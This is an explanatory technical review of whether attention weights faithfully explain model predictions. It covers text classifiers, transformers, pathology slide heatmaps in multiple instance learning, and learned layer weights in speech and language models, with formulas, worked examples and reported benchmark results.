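The simple network did better with the borrowed weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention measures word importance in a way that does not depend on one model. The result concerns association more than functional dependence, because it shows that the weights carry information about the label but not that they describe how the BiLSTM reached its prediction. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before setting the weights, so some of the gain may come from context that the simple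 network otherwise lacks.

The adversary in the last row is a complete network, trained to match the original network's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found adversaries with about the same F1 scores as the original networks but clearly different attention weights. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of weights differ, averaged 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. But for a similar change in the predictions, the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace found by searching separately for each text.

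For both film datasets, the adversary's weights helped the simple network much less than the original weights did, although the adversary itself classified about as well as the original model. The diabetes result is less clear because the adversary had an F1 score of only 0.690. For anaemia, the adversary's weights worked just as well as the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute partly to the greater similarity between the two sets.

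An adversary has its own vectors and output layer, so its scores $s_k$ differ too, and each heatmap might correctly describe its own network. The adversary therefore does not prove that either heatmap is unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants, plausible or faithful. They accept that their adversaries should make anyone who looks to attention for the only true explanation of a prediction hesitate.

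The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. None of these experiments shows that trained weights are arbitrary or supports reading a large weight on a word as proof that the prediction depends on that word.

### Later work on text classifiers

If mixing by the encoder is the main problem, attention should matter more when each vector stays closer to its own word. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) examined this by changing how networks are trained, including by having them also predict hidden words. On newsgroup posts, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the ordinary network's score from 90.9 to 81.1, and that of the network also trained to predict hidden words from 91.5 to 15.2. Alternative attention weights that preserved the predictions also became harder to find for nearly all datasets.

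How well attention explains a model also depends on the task. The survey *Attention, please!* (2021) reports that attention agrees poorly with other importance measures in recurrent encoders but is essential for explaining models that compare two texts. When one of the texts is a question, it determines which part of the other is relevant, so equal or shuffled weights are more likely to lose the answer.

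Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, replaced experiments with exact formulas for a classifier with one attention layer. For a single attention head (one set of attention weights), and with $e_k$ as the vector that represents word *k* at the input, their gradient amounts to

$$\nabla_{e_k} L = a_k\,\nabla_{e_k} s_k + a_k\,(s_k - L)\,\nabla_{e_k} u_k.$$

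The first term is the word's effect through its own score, and the second is its effect through the attention weights. Jain and Wallace held the weights fixed when they computed gradients, so their gradients omit the second term.

Lopardo and colleagues also show that LIME, which varies a text by leaving out words, gives each word a value of roughly

$$\tfrac{3}{2}\,\big(a_k s_k - a_k^{0} s_k^{0}\big),$$

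where the superscript 0 marks the placeholder that LIME inserts for a missing word. The approximation assumes a long text without repeated words. Both formulas contain the score $s_k$, which attention weights leave out. In one review, the attention weights ranked "popular" as the most important word, while every other method disagreed. All methods highlighted "questionable", but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive review. *Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) likewise found high attention on strongly emotional words but expected it for praise and criticism alike, because the weights don't distinguish direction.

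Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more insight than attention weights alone. They are right in that these methods take the output layer into account, but the methods can still assign importance to suppressors. The formulas also cover only a single layer, and Lopardo and colleagues caution that they may not apply directly to deeper models.

### Attention in transformers

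Current language models are transformers, which have dozens of attention layers, each with several heads. At every position in the text, each head takes a weighted average of vectors from that position and, in models that generate text, from earlier ones. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the explanatory value of attention weights contested and notes that the earlier experiments mostly concerned classifiers. For models that generate text, it proposes intervening on the attention, verifying that 16% to 24% of it has moved, and then checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

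People still use attention to trace a model's output to parts of its prompt, for example to find an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a baseline that averages the attention from the answer to each token (a word or piece of a word) over all heads and layers. This average gives every head equal weight and relies on the vector at a token's position still representing that token.

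The second assumption is doubtful after the first layer, because every vector has by then absorbed information from other positions. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by tracing information back through the layers. Sarpong and Commey give its formula as

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big),$$

where *L* is here the number of layers and $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$. The identity matrix *I* stands for the skip connection around the attention layer. Rollout accounts for mixing between positions, but it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply.

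These vectors, called value vectors, differ greatly in length. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a vector of length 0.1 and 10% to one of length 5. The first adds a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second adds one of length 0.5. Similarly, in many transformers the first token of a text has a short value vector but receives a great deal of attention, even when it has little meaning. Such tokens are called attention sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) shows that attention to short value vectors leaves the representation almost unchanged, so a head can have almost no effect by attending mostly to a sink.

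Direction matters as well as length. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measure how much of a layer's output $o_i$ at position *i* comes from token *j*:

$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector after the head's output transformation. The cosine is negative if $v_j$ is at more than 90 degrees to the output. For one head, the contributions sum to one, but individual contributions can be negative or greater than one. Treating the scores in the three-word example as one-dimensional vectors gives contributions of 0.6, 1.2 and −0.8.

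Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested this measure against raw attention and two intermediate versions that include vector length but not direction. They ranked tokens by each measure, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer of four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded how well the models still predicted text. Contribution weights identified the important tokens best, and raw attention did worst.

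This test favours the new measure somewhat. Setting a value vector to zero without rescaling the weights subtracts exactly $a_{ij}v_j$ from the layer's output, which is the quantity that contribution weights measure. With rescaling, as in Serrano and Smith's test, the first word in the example would have no effect despite its contribution of 0.6. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also left the sinks in place in their main comparison, because they wanted to measure the importance of meaningful tokens. A test of functional dependence would have to include sinks. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's analysis suggests that sinks actively suppress information, and *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) similarly finds that sink vectors point slightly away from the others. The paper calls it a "category error" to treat the most attended tokens as a uniform signal of relevance.

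Attention sinks affect gradients too. According to *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026), the gradient for a value vector is the sum of the gradients from later positions, each multiplied by that position's attention weight on the vector. A sink can therefore have a large gradient simply because many positions attend to it.

Contribution weights also omit a token's effect on the attention weights of other tokens. Suppose a fourth word in the example has almost no weight but causes the model to shift the 0.1 from word 3 to word 2. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.1, yet the fourth word's contribution is close to zero.

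Layer-wise relevance propagation can account for such effects by working backwards through the attention calculation. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that this requires an additional rule for dividing relevance between an attention weight and the value vector it multiplies. The fourth word again gets no credit if the rule assigns all the relevance to the value vector, but if some goes to the weight, the method can pass that share back to the words that determined the weight.

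Propagation rules can still lose relevance, because attention weights depend on word order as well as the words themselves. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that rules ignoring the model's encoding of position are unfaithful on a simple task whose answer depends only on position. On that task, a map that divides all the credit among the words gives none to position.

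## Attention heatmaps on tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose many cancers by examining thin slices of stained tissue. A scan of one slice can have billions of pixels, too many for a neural network to process at once. Software therefore cuts the scan into patches, often more than 10,000, and an image network turns each patch into a vector. An attention layer then pools these vectors just as it pools word vectors. Colouring each patch by its attention weight gives a heatmap of the tissue, which researchers use to check models and to look for unknown signs of disease.

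Attention might explain these models better than it explains text classifiers, because in the basic design each vector comes only from its own patch, so a weight on a vector is a weight on that patch. In Serrano and Smith's tests, the text networks without an encoder had the same property, and ranking their words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients.

### One label for thousands of patches

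Marking every tumour region by hand takes experts a long time, so most training slides have only one label for the whole slide, such as "tumour" or "normal". Learning from labelled groups of unlabelled items is called multiple instance learning (MIL). The standard version assumes that each patch of a slide has a hidden label of 0 or 1, and that the slide is positive if at least one patch has the label 1.

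Earlier models either scored each patch and combined the scores, or combined the patch vectors and classified the result. Patch scores can show which patches triggered the label, but they are often inaccurate because there are no patch labels to train them on. Combining the vectors tends to classify slides better but gives no patch scores. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed attention pooling as a way to get both advantages. A small network computes the raw score of patch *k* from its vector $h_k$,

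$$u_k = v^\top \tanh(V h_k),$$

where *V* and *v* are trained constants, and a softmax turns the raw scores into attention weights.

Ilse and colleagues claim only that, ideally, the patches likely to be positive in a positive slide should receive high attention weights, which can then serve as a proxy for patch scores. They don't extend this claim to negative slides. Training doesn't enforce the ideal, because the slide's label constrains only the pooled result.

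### What the weights leave out

A patch's attention weight $a_k$ does not indicate its score $s_k$, the output the model would give if that patch received all the attention. In a model that predicts survival, a strong immune response may suggest a longer life and an aggressive tumour a shorter one. Patches showing either can receive high weights, and a heatmap shows them in the same colour.

In *DTFD-MIL*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022) trained an attention model on CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides with and without metastases, and drew heatmaps for parts of five slides. Even the attention maps of tumour-free slides always had strongly highlighted regions, which a viewer would take for tumour. Five examples are few, but there are two general reasons to expect this result.

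The colour scale of a heatmap can exaggerate small differences in attention. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, rescaled the weights of each slide so that the smallest became 0 and the largest 1. A slide with nearly equal weights therefore still has a patch in the brightest colour, whether or not it contains a tumour.

The other reason is that training, as with words, can teach the attention network to give high weight to strong evidence either for or against a tumour. A bright region in a tumour-free slide may be tissue that the model correctly uses as evidence against a tumour.

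To recover the missing direction, Zhang and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the pooled vectors and derived a tumour probability for each patch. Most of the falsely highlighted regions then came out negative. If the output layer is linear, their formula amounts to $a_k s_k$, the patch's contribution to the output, which a softmax over the classes converts into a probability. With thousands of patches, most weights are so small that this probability stays close to ½ whatever the patch shows. Zhang and colleagues left such patches out of their maps because these patches contain little information. The probability is better understood as a signed contribution than as the chance that a patch contains cancer.

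Attention weights also omit interactions between patches. In the basic design, a patch's raw score depends on that patch alone, and the other patches affect its weight only through the softmax. But a gene mutation may change the tumour, the tissue around it and healthy tissue further away, and a model may need to consider all three together.

### Sending the prediction back to the patches

In *xMIL*, Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024) replaced the hidden patch labels of the standard theory with evidence scores. A patch's score is positive if the patch supports the slide's label, negative if it contradicts the label and zero if it is irrelevant. The score may depend on the other patches in the slide.

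To estimate these scores, they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which shares out the prediction backwards through the network. The difficult part is the attention layer. Their rule, which they took from earlier work on transformers, treats the attention weights as constants. For attention pooling, entry *d* of the pooled vector *z* passes its relevance to the patches in proportion to what each one added:

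$$R(h_{kd}) = \frac{a_k h_{kd}}{\sum_i a_i h_{id}}\,R(z_d)$$

If the output layer is linear with weights $w_d$, then $R(z_d) = w_d z_d$. The denominator is $z_d$, so it cancels and leaves $a_k w_d h_{kd}$. Summing over *d* gives $a_k s_k$, the same contribution as before. The relevance of all patches adds up to the model's output.

Hense and colleagues compared this method with several others. The simplest, called "single", passes one patch at a time through the model as if it were the whole slide. The softmax then gives that patch a weight of 1, so the output is $s_k$. An invented slide with three patches and a linear output shows how the methods differ:

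| Patch | Attention weight | Single | Relevance | Output without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 1.44 |

The model's output is 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1. Attention shows only the first factor of each contribution, and "single" shows only the second. Relevance combines both factors but, as with words, a patch's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it. Patch 1 has the highest relevance, yet removing it raises the output.

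The relevance rule treats the attention weights as constant, so it also assigns no relevance to a patch that only changes how much attention other patches receive, which can happen in transformers.

### Bags of digits with known answers

No one knows the true evidence scores of a real slide, so Hense and colleagues first built toy slides out of handwritten digits. There were three tasks:

- In 4-Bags, the class depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
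- In Pos-Neg, the digits 4, 6 and 8 count as positive and 5, 7 and 9 as negative. The bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more different positive digits than negative ones.
- In Adjacent Pairs, the bag belongs to class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4. A 4 is evidence for this class only if there is also a 3.

The score measures how well a method ranks supporting digits at the top and contradicting digits at the bottom. A perfect score is 1. "Pooling" is the basic attention model, and "transformer" is a model in which patches exchange information first.

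| Task and model | Random | Attention | Single | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-Bags, pooling | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 4-Bags, transformer | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Pos-Neg, pooling | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Pos-Neg, transformer | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Adjacent Pairs, pooling | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
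| Adjacent Pairs, transformer | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Attention does worst in Pos-Neg, where positive and negative evidence compete most directly. Relevance is best in every row except one. Its lead over "single" is only 0.01 to 0.02 in Pos-Neg, where each digit always means the same thing, but 0.04 to 0.05 in the other tasks, where context matters. "Single" can't account for context because it gives a digit the same score in every bag.

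The answer key describes the task, not what the trained model learned. This matters little in 4-Bags, which the models solved perfectly, but in Adjacent Pairs the basic model reached an AUROC of only 0.88. If a model has learned the rule imperfectly, a faithful map of it should disagree with the key in places, so not all the low scores in the last two rows reflect errors in the maps.

### Removing patches from real slides

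For real tissue, Hense and colleagues used a deletion test, removing whole patches and averaging the model's score for the correct class. The four tasks were finding metastases (CAMELYON16), telling two types of lung cancer apart, detecting infection with human papillomavirus (HPV) in head and neck tumours, and detecting mutations of the gene TP53 in lung tumours. Pathologists can do the first two by eye, but HPV infection normally requires an additional test. The table covers only slides that the models classified correctly, and lower values are better:

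| Task and model | Random | Attention | Single | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases, pooling | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Lung cancer type, pooling | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| HPV, pooling | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| TP53, pooling | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Metastases, transformer | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
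| Lung cancer type, transformer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| HPV, transformer | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| TP53, transformer | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.24 |

Relevance does best in all eight rows. In the basic model, attention is nearly as good as "single" for finding metastases but hardly better than a random order for HPV. The basic model processes each patch separately, so encoder mixing, which explained much of attention's weakness with words, cannot fully explain its weakness here. For TP53 in the transformer, however, attention beats every method except relevance.

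In this deletion test, Hense and colleagues could drop patches without filling the gaps, as tests on photographs require, because these models accept any number of patches. However, not every smaller slide is a natural input. In one HPV example, the transformer gave the whole slide a score close to 0 but gave each patch on its own a score between 0.95 and 0.97. This could not happen in a pooling model with a linear output, because the slide's output is an average of the patch scores. The transformer evidently processes a slide with one patch quite differently from a slide with thousands, so the last steps of a deletion curve may be unreliable too.

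For the same slide, the relevance map showed evidence for HPV along the tumour's border and stronger evidence against it inside. The attention map could not have separated the two. A pathologist then found a higher density of lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, at the border, which is a known but not universal sign of HPV.

### A comparison across sixty settings

The group that developed the relevance method also ran the 2024 tests. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison from the same group, but its results do not simply favour the group's own method. It tests all 60 combinations of ten datasets, two patch encoders and three kinds of model. Besides the four earlier tasks, the models predicted the survival of patients with four kinds of cancer and two continuous quantities in breast cancer: the activity of the gene AURKA and a score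 for defects in DNA repair. The third kind of model, MambaMIL, runs the patches through a sequence-processing layer before attention pools them.

Heatmaps for continuous quantities need a reference value, because a patch can only be evidence that the quantity is above or below some level. For the DNA repair score, the researchers retrained the model to predict how far above or below 42, a cutoff used in clinics, the score was.

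The test removes patches in 100 steps, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. The result is the area between the two curves:

$$\text{SRG} = \text{average output}_{\text{lowest first}} - \text{average output}_{\text{highest first}}$$

For every slide, the researchers ranked six methods and a random order from 1 (best) to 7. Averaged over all settings, the "single" method came first with a mean rank of 1.8, followed by relevance propagation with 2.1 and integrated gradients with 2.8. Gradient times input, attention and squared gradients had mean ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. In several settings, attention was hardly better than a random order.

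The ranking depended most on the kind of model. Relevance propagation was consistently best for transformers, and "single" was best for the pooling and Mamba models. The three-patch example suggests why "single" does well in pooling models even though it ignores the attention weights. Removing the patch with the highest score can never raise a weighted average, and removing the one with the lowest score can never lower it. An order based on "single" therefore moves the output of a linear pooling model in the right direction at every step of both curves. Relevance removes patch 1 first, which raises the output from 1.1 to 1.33 instead of lowering it. But "single" may begin with patches that receive almost no attention, so the output changes slowly at first. This may partly explain why it did worse than relevance in the 2024 test, which removed patches in only one direction.

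The same test puts attention at a disadvantage because attention weights don't show whether a patch raises or lowers the output. Suppose two patches with equally high weights have scores of 5 and −5, and the rest of the slide is neutral. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so the attention ranking looks useless even though the output depends heavily on each patch. This fits the finding that attention was more competitive in classification than in the other tasks. In tumour detection, for example, most of the highly weighted patches in a positive slide probably support the same answer. A low score in this test therefore shows that attention fails to order patches from strongest support to strongest opposition, which is how people usually read a heatmap. The model's output may still depend on the highlighted patches.

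Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods they tested assign credit to one patch at a time and cannot explicitly describe interactions between patches. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026), a successor from the same group, addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behaviour matches readable decision rules that combine several tissue features.

### Comparing heatmaps with gene activity

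A deletion test checks a heatmap against the model. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also checked heatmaps against a biological measurement that the model had not been given. Spatial transcriptomics records gene activity at many points of a tissue slice. The researchers divided four such slices, from four breast cancers, into pieces of at most 10 by 10 patches and added up the activity of a gene within each piece. They trained a transformer on three slices to predict this total from the stained image, then examined its heatmaps on the fourth. They repeated this so that each slice was held out once.

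They did this for the genes FASN and ERBB2. The predicted totals correlated with the measured ones at 0.80 for FASN and 0.75 for ERBB2. For FASN, the maps from relevance propagation, integrated gradients and "single" correlated with the patch-by-patch measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slices. On the fourth, relevance propagation failed while the other two did moderately well. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.37 to 0.64 on two slices, about 0.3 on another and about 0.15 on the last. For both genes, attention maps consistently matched the measurements less well than the other maps.

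This is stronger evidence than an expert's impression that a map looks right, because the measurement does not depend on anyone's expectations. But a poor match can mean either that the map misrepresents the model or that the model relies on something other than the tissue where the gene is active. The task also favoured maps that score one patch at a time, because the target was a plain sum over patches. The researchers rightly call the experiment a proof of concept, since it used two genes and four slices. If the result holds up, a hospital could use a few slices with spatial measurements to check a model that otherwise predicts only one number per slide.

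A second case study used relevance maps to check whether one HPV model used different strategies on different slides. For each HPV-positive slide, the researchers took the 10% of patches with the highest relevance and counted the cells of each type. They grouped slides with similar counts. In one group, the relevant patches contained many immune cells within the tumour, a known sign of HPV. In another, the immune cells lay outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. The model may have learned to recognise the tonsil, where HPV-related tumours are common, rather than the infection.

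A third group consisted mostly of patches dominated by tumour cells. In five of these slides, a pathologist found none of the typical signs of HPV and some features typical of HPV-negative tumours, such as few immune cells. The model might have picked up a pattern that pathologists don't know about, or used some artefact that happens to occur with HPV. A map can suggest both hypotheses, but deciding between them takes new data, such as how the model classifies HPV-negative tumours from the tonsil.

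### Is a highlighted patch different from normal tissue?

A doctor who sees a bright patch may want to know whether the tissue there is abnormal at all. Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, turned this into a significance test:

1. Select the patches whose raw attention scores exceed a fixed threshold.
2. For each selected patch, find the *k* most similar patches in a reference set of normal tissue.
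3. Among these *k*, choose the most central one as the reference.
4. Test whether the selected patch and the reference differ by more than random variation would explain.

An ordinary test would give wrong *p*-values here because the data determine which patches it compares. A patch that stands out among thousands of normal ones is likely to be unusual by chance, which makes false alarms more common. Choosing a reference because it resembles that patch makes the difference look small, which hides real abnormalities. Selective inference corrects for both effects by comparing the observed difference only with random outcomes that would have led to the same selections.

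In simulations where the right answer was known, the corrected test kept false alarms at the intended 5%. The uncorrected test, which ignores the selection by attention, differed little at an ordinary threshold. But it produced far too many false alarms when the researchers raised the threshold so that only one normal patch in 10,000 passed.

For CAMELYON16, Hashimoto and colleagues used slides from one of the two hospitals and only those with large metastases. They set the threshold so that 5% of patches from separate normal slides would pass. The results were:

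| | 30 normal slides | 9 tumour slides |
|---|---|---|
| Patches above the threshold | 297 | 1,962 |
| Significant, corrected test | 3.7% | 57.0% |
| Significant, Bonferroni correction | 0% | 11.7% |

After a Bonferroni correction, a standard but cautious way to allow for many comparisons, 43% of the highly attended patches in tumour slides did not differ significantly from normal tissue. Some of these patches may be normal, and the test may have lacked the power to detect a difference in others.

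In the first row, the threshold selected about 10 patches per normal slide and 218 per tumour slide, a difference the paper does not emphasise. Attention therefore does distinguish slides with large tumours from normal ones when the same threshold applies to all slides. Much of the misleading brightness in tumour-free slides may come from rescaling each map separately.

The test does not measure faithfulness, because it does not use the model's prediction. A tissue fold or an ink mark could differ significantly from normal tissue without being cancer, whether or not the model depends on it. The 5% rate also applies to each patch separately. If a slide had 218 selected patches and all were normal, about 11 would still be significant.

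One can test whether the prediction depends on a patch by removing it from the slide, or by copying it into a tumour-free slide, and seeing whether the prediction changes. In a linear pooling model, adding a patch with score *s* and weight *a* moves the output from *L* to $L + a(s-L)$. One tumour patch with a tiny weight among thousands of others may therefore barely change the output, even if the model classifies it perfectly on its own. "Single" would rate such a patch highly, whereas inserting it shows how little it affects the prediction in context.

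### Models designed for better maps

Instead of explaining an existing model, one can build a model whose structure provides the explanation. Additive MIL, which Hense and colleagues included in their toy tests, applies the output network $\psi$ to each weighted patch before adding up the results:

$$\text{ordinary: } \psi\Big(\sum_k a_k h_k\Big), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_k \psi(a_k h_k)$$

The output is then a sum of signed patch scores, and the map is faithful by design in the sense that these scores add up to the prediction. If $\psi$ is linear and has no constant term, the two formulas are identical, so an ordinary attention model already provides such scores as $a_k s_k$. The additive design only changes models with a nonlinear output network, which lose the ability to combine evidence from several patches after pooling.

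In the toy tasks, the additive model performed worse than the ordinary one, with AUROCs of 0.98 versus 1.00 in 4-Bags, 0.89 versus 0.97 in Pos-Neg, and 0.77 versus 0.88 in Adjacent Pairs. Its patch scores also agreed less well with the answer key than the ordinary model's relevance scores did. When a model has learned the task less well, its map can be wrong about the task even if it is perfectly faithful to the model.

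Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, keep ordinary pooling but train two attention networks side by side. The factual one makes the prediction. The counterfactual one must stay close to it and yet weaken the case for the correct class. Both use the same patch vectors and the same output layer. If that layer is linear, the difference between their outputs is

$$\sum_k \big(a_k - a_k^{\text{cf}}\big)\,s_k,$$

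where $a_k^{\text{cf}}$ is the counterfactual weight. The easiest way to make this large with small changes is to move attention from patches with high scores to patches with low ones. Comparing the two maps therefore reveals the direction that a single attention map lacks.

Chraki and colleagues tested the method on two of the digit tasks. The table gives the AUROC for classifying bags and two scores for the maps, all in percent. One map score measures only how well a method finds supporting digits, and the other also counts how well it finds contradicting ones.

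| Task | Model and map | Bags | Supporting digits | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent Pairs | Ordinary attention | 85.7 | 76.9 | 61.5 |
| | Additive, patch scores | 81.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| | Transformer, attention | 94.6 | 81.5 | 61.7 |
| | CAR-MIL | 94.1 | 85.7 | 84.6 |
| 4-Bags | Ordinary attention | 99.1 | 86.8 | 53.1 |
| | Additive, patch scores | 97.0 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| | Transformer, attention | 99.5 | 81.6 | 51.9 |
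| | CAR-MIL | 99.6 | 86.8 | 89.7 |

In 4-Bags, CAR-MIL's factual map finds supporting digits exactly as well as ordinary attention. The entire improvement comes from the counterfactual map, which the other models don't have. To find contradicting digits with ordinary attention, the researchers had to reverse its ranking, which assumes that the least attended digits are evidence against the class. In Adjacent Pairs, the factual map and the bag classification also improve.

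Chraki and colleagues report that CAR-MIL's accuracy remained competitive on five pathology datasets and improved most on the harder tasks. On breast cancer slides, removing the patches with the highest attention reduced its performance more than it reduced an ordinary attention model's. This suggests that CAR-MIL's predictions depend more on the patches it highlights, but the comparison involves two different models. To get these maps, a hospital that already uses an ordinary attention model would have to retrain it, and the maps would explain only the retrained model.

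### When attention maps are still useful

The CAR-MIL table also supports a more limited use of ordinary attention. Attention finds supporting digits quite well and fails mainly when the map also has to show which digits are evidence against the class. Someone who only wants to know where to look first in a slide that the model has classified as cancerous may not need to know whether each patch counts for or against that class. The model also computes attention weights anyway, whereas "single" requires a separate pass for every patch.

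Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight can mark evidence for or against a tumour, which can help in selecting patches. Zhang and colleagues' full method splits a slide's patches into several groups, applies an attention model to each group and passes a summary of each to a second model. On CAMELYON16, the AUROC was 0.907 when the summary was the patch with the highest tumour probability and 0.945 when it was the most attended patch. Passing on both the patch with the highest tumour probability and the one with the lowest gave 0.941. Selecting only the patch with the highest tumour probability leaves out evidence against a tumour, which apparently also helps the second model.

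Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues recommend explaining predictions with relevance propagation for transformers and with "single" for pooling and Mamba models, especially when the target is survival or a continuous quantity. They suggest integrated gradients when the other two are hard to implement. The choice also depends on whether the map must separate irrelevant tissue from tissue that contradicts the prediction. Relevance propagation can do this, but "single" often lacks the natural zero point it would need. Because the best method varied between settings, they advise testing several on the model in question before interpreting any maps.

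## Learned weights over the layers of speech and language models

The weighted average that merges words or patches can also merge the layers of a network. A large network trained on text or speech computes a vector at every layer for each word or moment of sound, and the most useful layer differs from task to task. Researchers who reuse such a network often freeze it, leaving its trained constants unchanged, and train only a small task model on top. The task model receives a mixture of the layers:

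$$z = \sum_l \alpha_l h_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector from layer *l*. The weights $\alpha_l$ come from a softmax, as in attention pooling, but they are usually the same for every input. They only describe how one task model combines the layers. Many researchers nonetheless read a large trained weight as a sign that the layer holds a lot of information about the task, which is a claim about statistical association.

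### From ELMo to SUPERB

The practice goes back to *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which introduced the language model ELMo and a learned weighted sum of its layers. The paper noted that activations are distributed differently in each layer, and that normalising the layers before weighting them sometimes helped. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (2018) plotted the weights learned for several tasks. The largest were always below the top layer, which the paper attributed to the top layers specialising in predicting words.

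Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, applied the method to BERT, a widely used language model, using eight linguistic tasks. They took higher weights as evidence that a layer contains more information about a task, and summarised each task by its centre of gravity, $\sum_l l\,\alpha_l$, the average layer number weighted by $\alpha_l$. Parts of speech came first, followed by grammatical structure, the roles of words in an event, and finally coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing).

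A second measure put the tasks in the same order. Tenney and colleagues trained one classifier on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and recorded how much each added layer improved the score. In the 24-layer version of BERT, however, the largest improvements for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple statistics solve many easy cases in the early layers. Their evidence is therefore better for the order of the tasks than for where in the network each one is solved.

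The speech benchmark *SUPERB* (2021) adopted the weighted sum because the last layer is not always the best, and this often improves performance considerably. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024), by Yang, Chang and colleagues from the SUPERB team, reports results for wav2vec 2.0 Base, a network trained on unlabelled recordings. Using the weighted sum instead of the last layer cut phoneme recognition errors from 28.4% to 5.7% and raised speaker identification accuracy from 45.6% to 75.2%. The weights are a by-product, but many papers analyse them. *An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024), for example, uses them to determine which layers contain significant information for a task, and cites nine earlier works as precedent.

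### Large weights on small numbers

A layer's contribution to the mixture depends on both its weight and how much its values vary. Suppose layer A has a spread of 10 and a weight of 0.1, while layer B has a spread of 1 and a weight of 0.9. A contributes 10 × 0.1 = 1 and B contributes 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, so A contributes more despite its much smaller weight. Dividing all of A's values by 10 would not change its information, but the weights would have to be 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B to produce the same mixture, apart from an overall factor that the task model can absorb.

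Yang and colleagues found an extreme case in the large version of wav2vec 2.0. Its last layer has much smaller values than the other layers and received an extremely large weight. When they trained task models on single layers, they found that the last one held little useful information. They infer that the weights both even out the scales of the layers and select the informative ones, but only the selection helps to show where the information is.

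The same problem had already misled researchers who study text. An earlier paper had concluded from the weights that XLNet, a relative of BERT, relies heavily for coreference on its embedding layer, which represents each word before any context enters. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, showed that the vectors in that layer are far shorter than those in XLNet's other layers, and argued that the large weight merely compensates for their shortness.

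They then trained a separate classifier on each layer and measured how well it compressed the correct labels, where a score of 1 is no better than guessing. For grammatical relations between words, the embedding layer scored 5.0, the lowest of all 13 layers, and the best layer scored 14.1. XLNet's linguistic information was in earlier layers than BERT's, but for this task it was not concentrated in the embedding layer.

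Scale matters less when comparing tasks on the same network. A layer's values have the same spread whether the task is tagging parts of speech or resolving coreference, so a difference between the two sets of weights can't come from scale alone. Fayyaz and colleagues also found that BERT's layers have similar vector lengths, so scale gives little reason to doubt the order that Tenney and colleagues reported.

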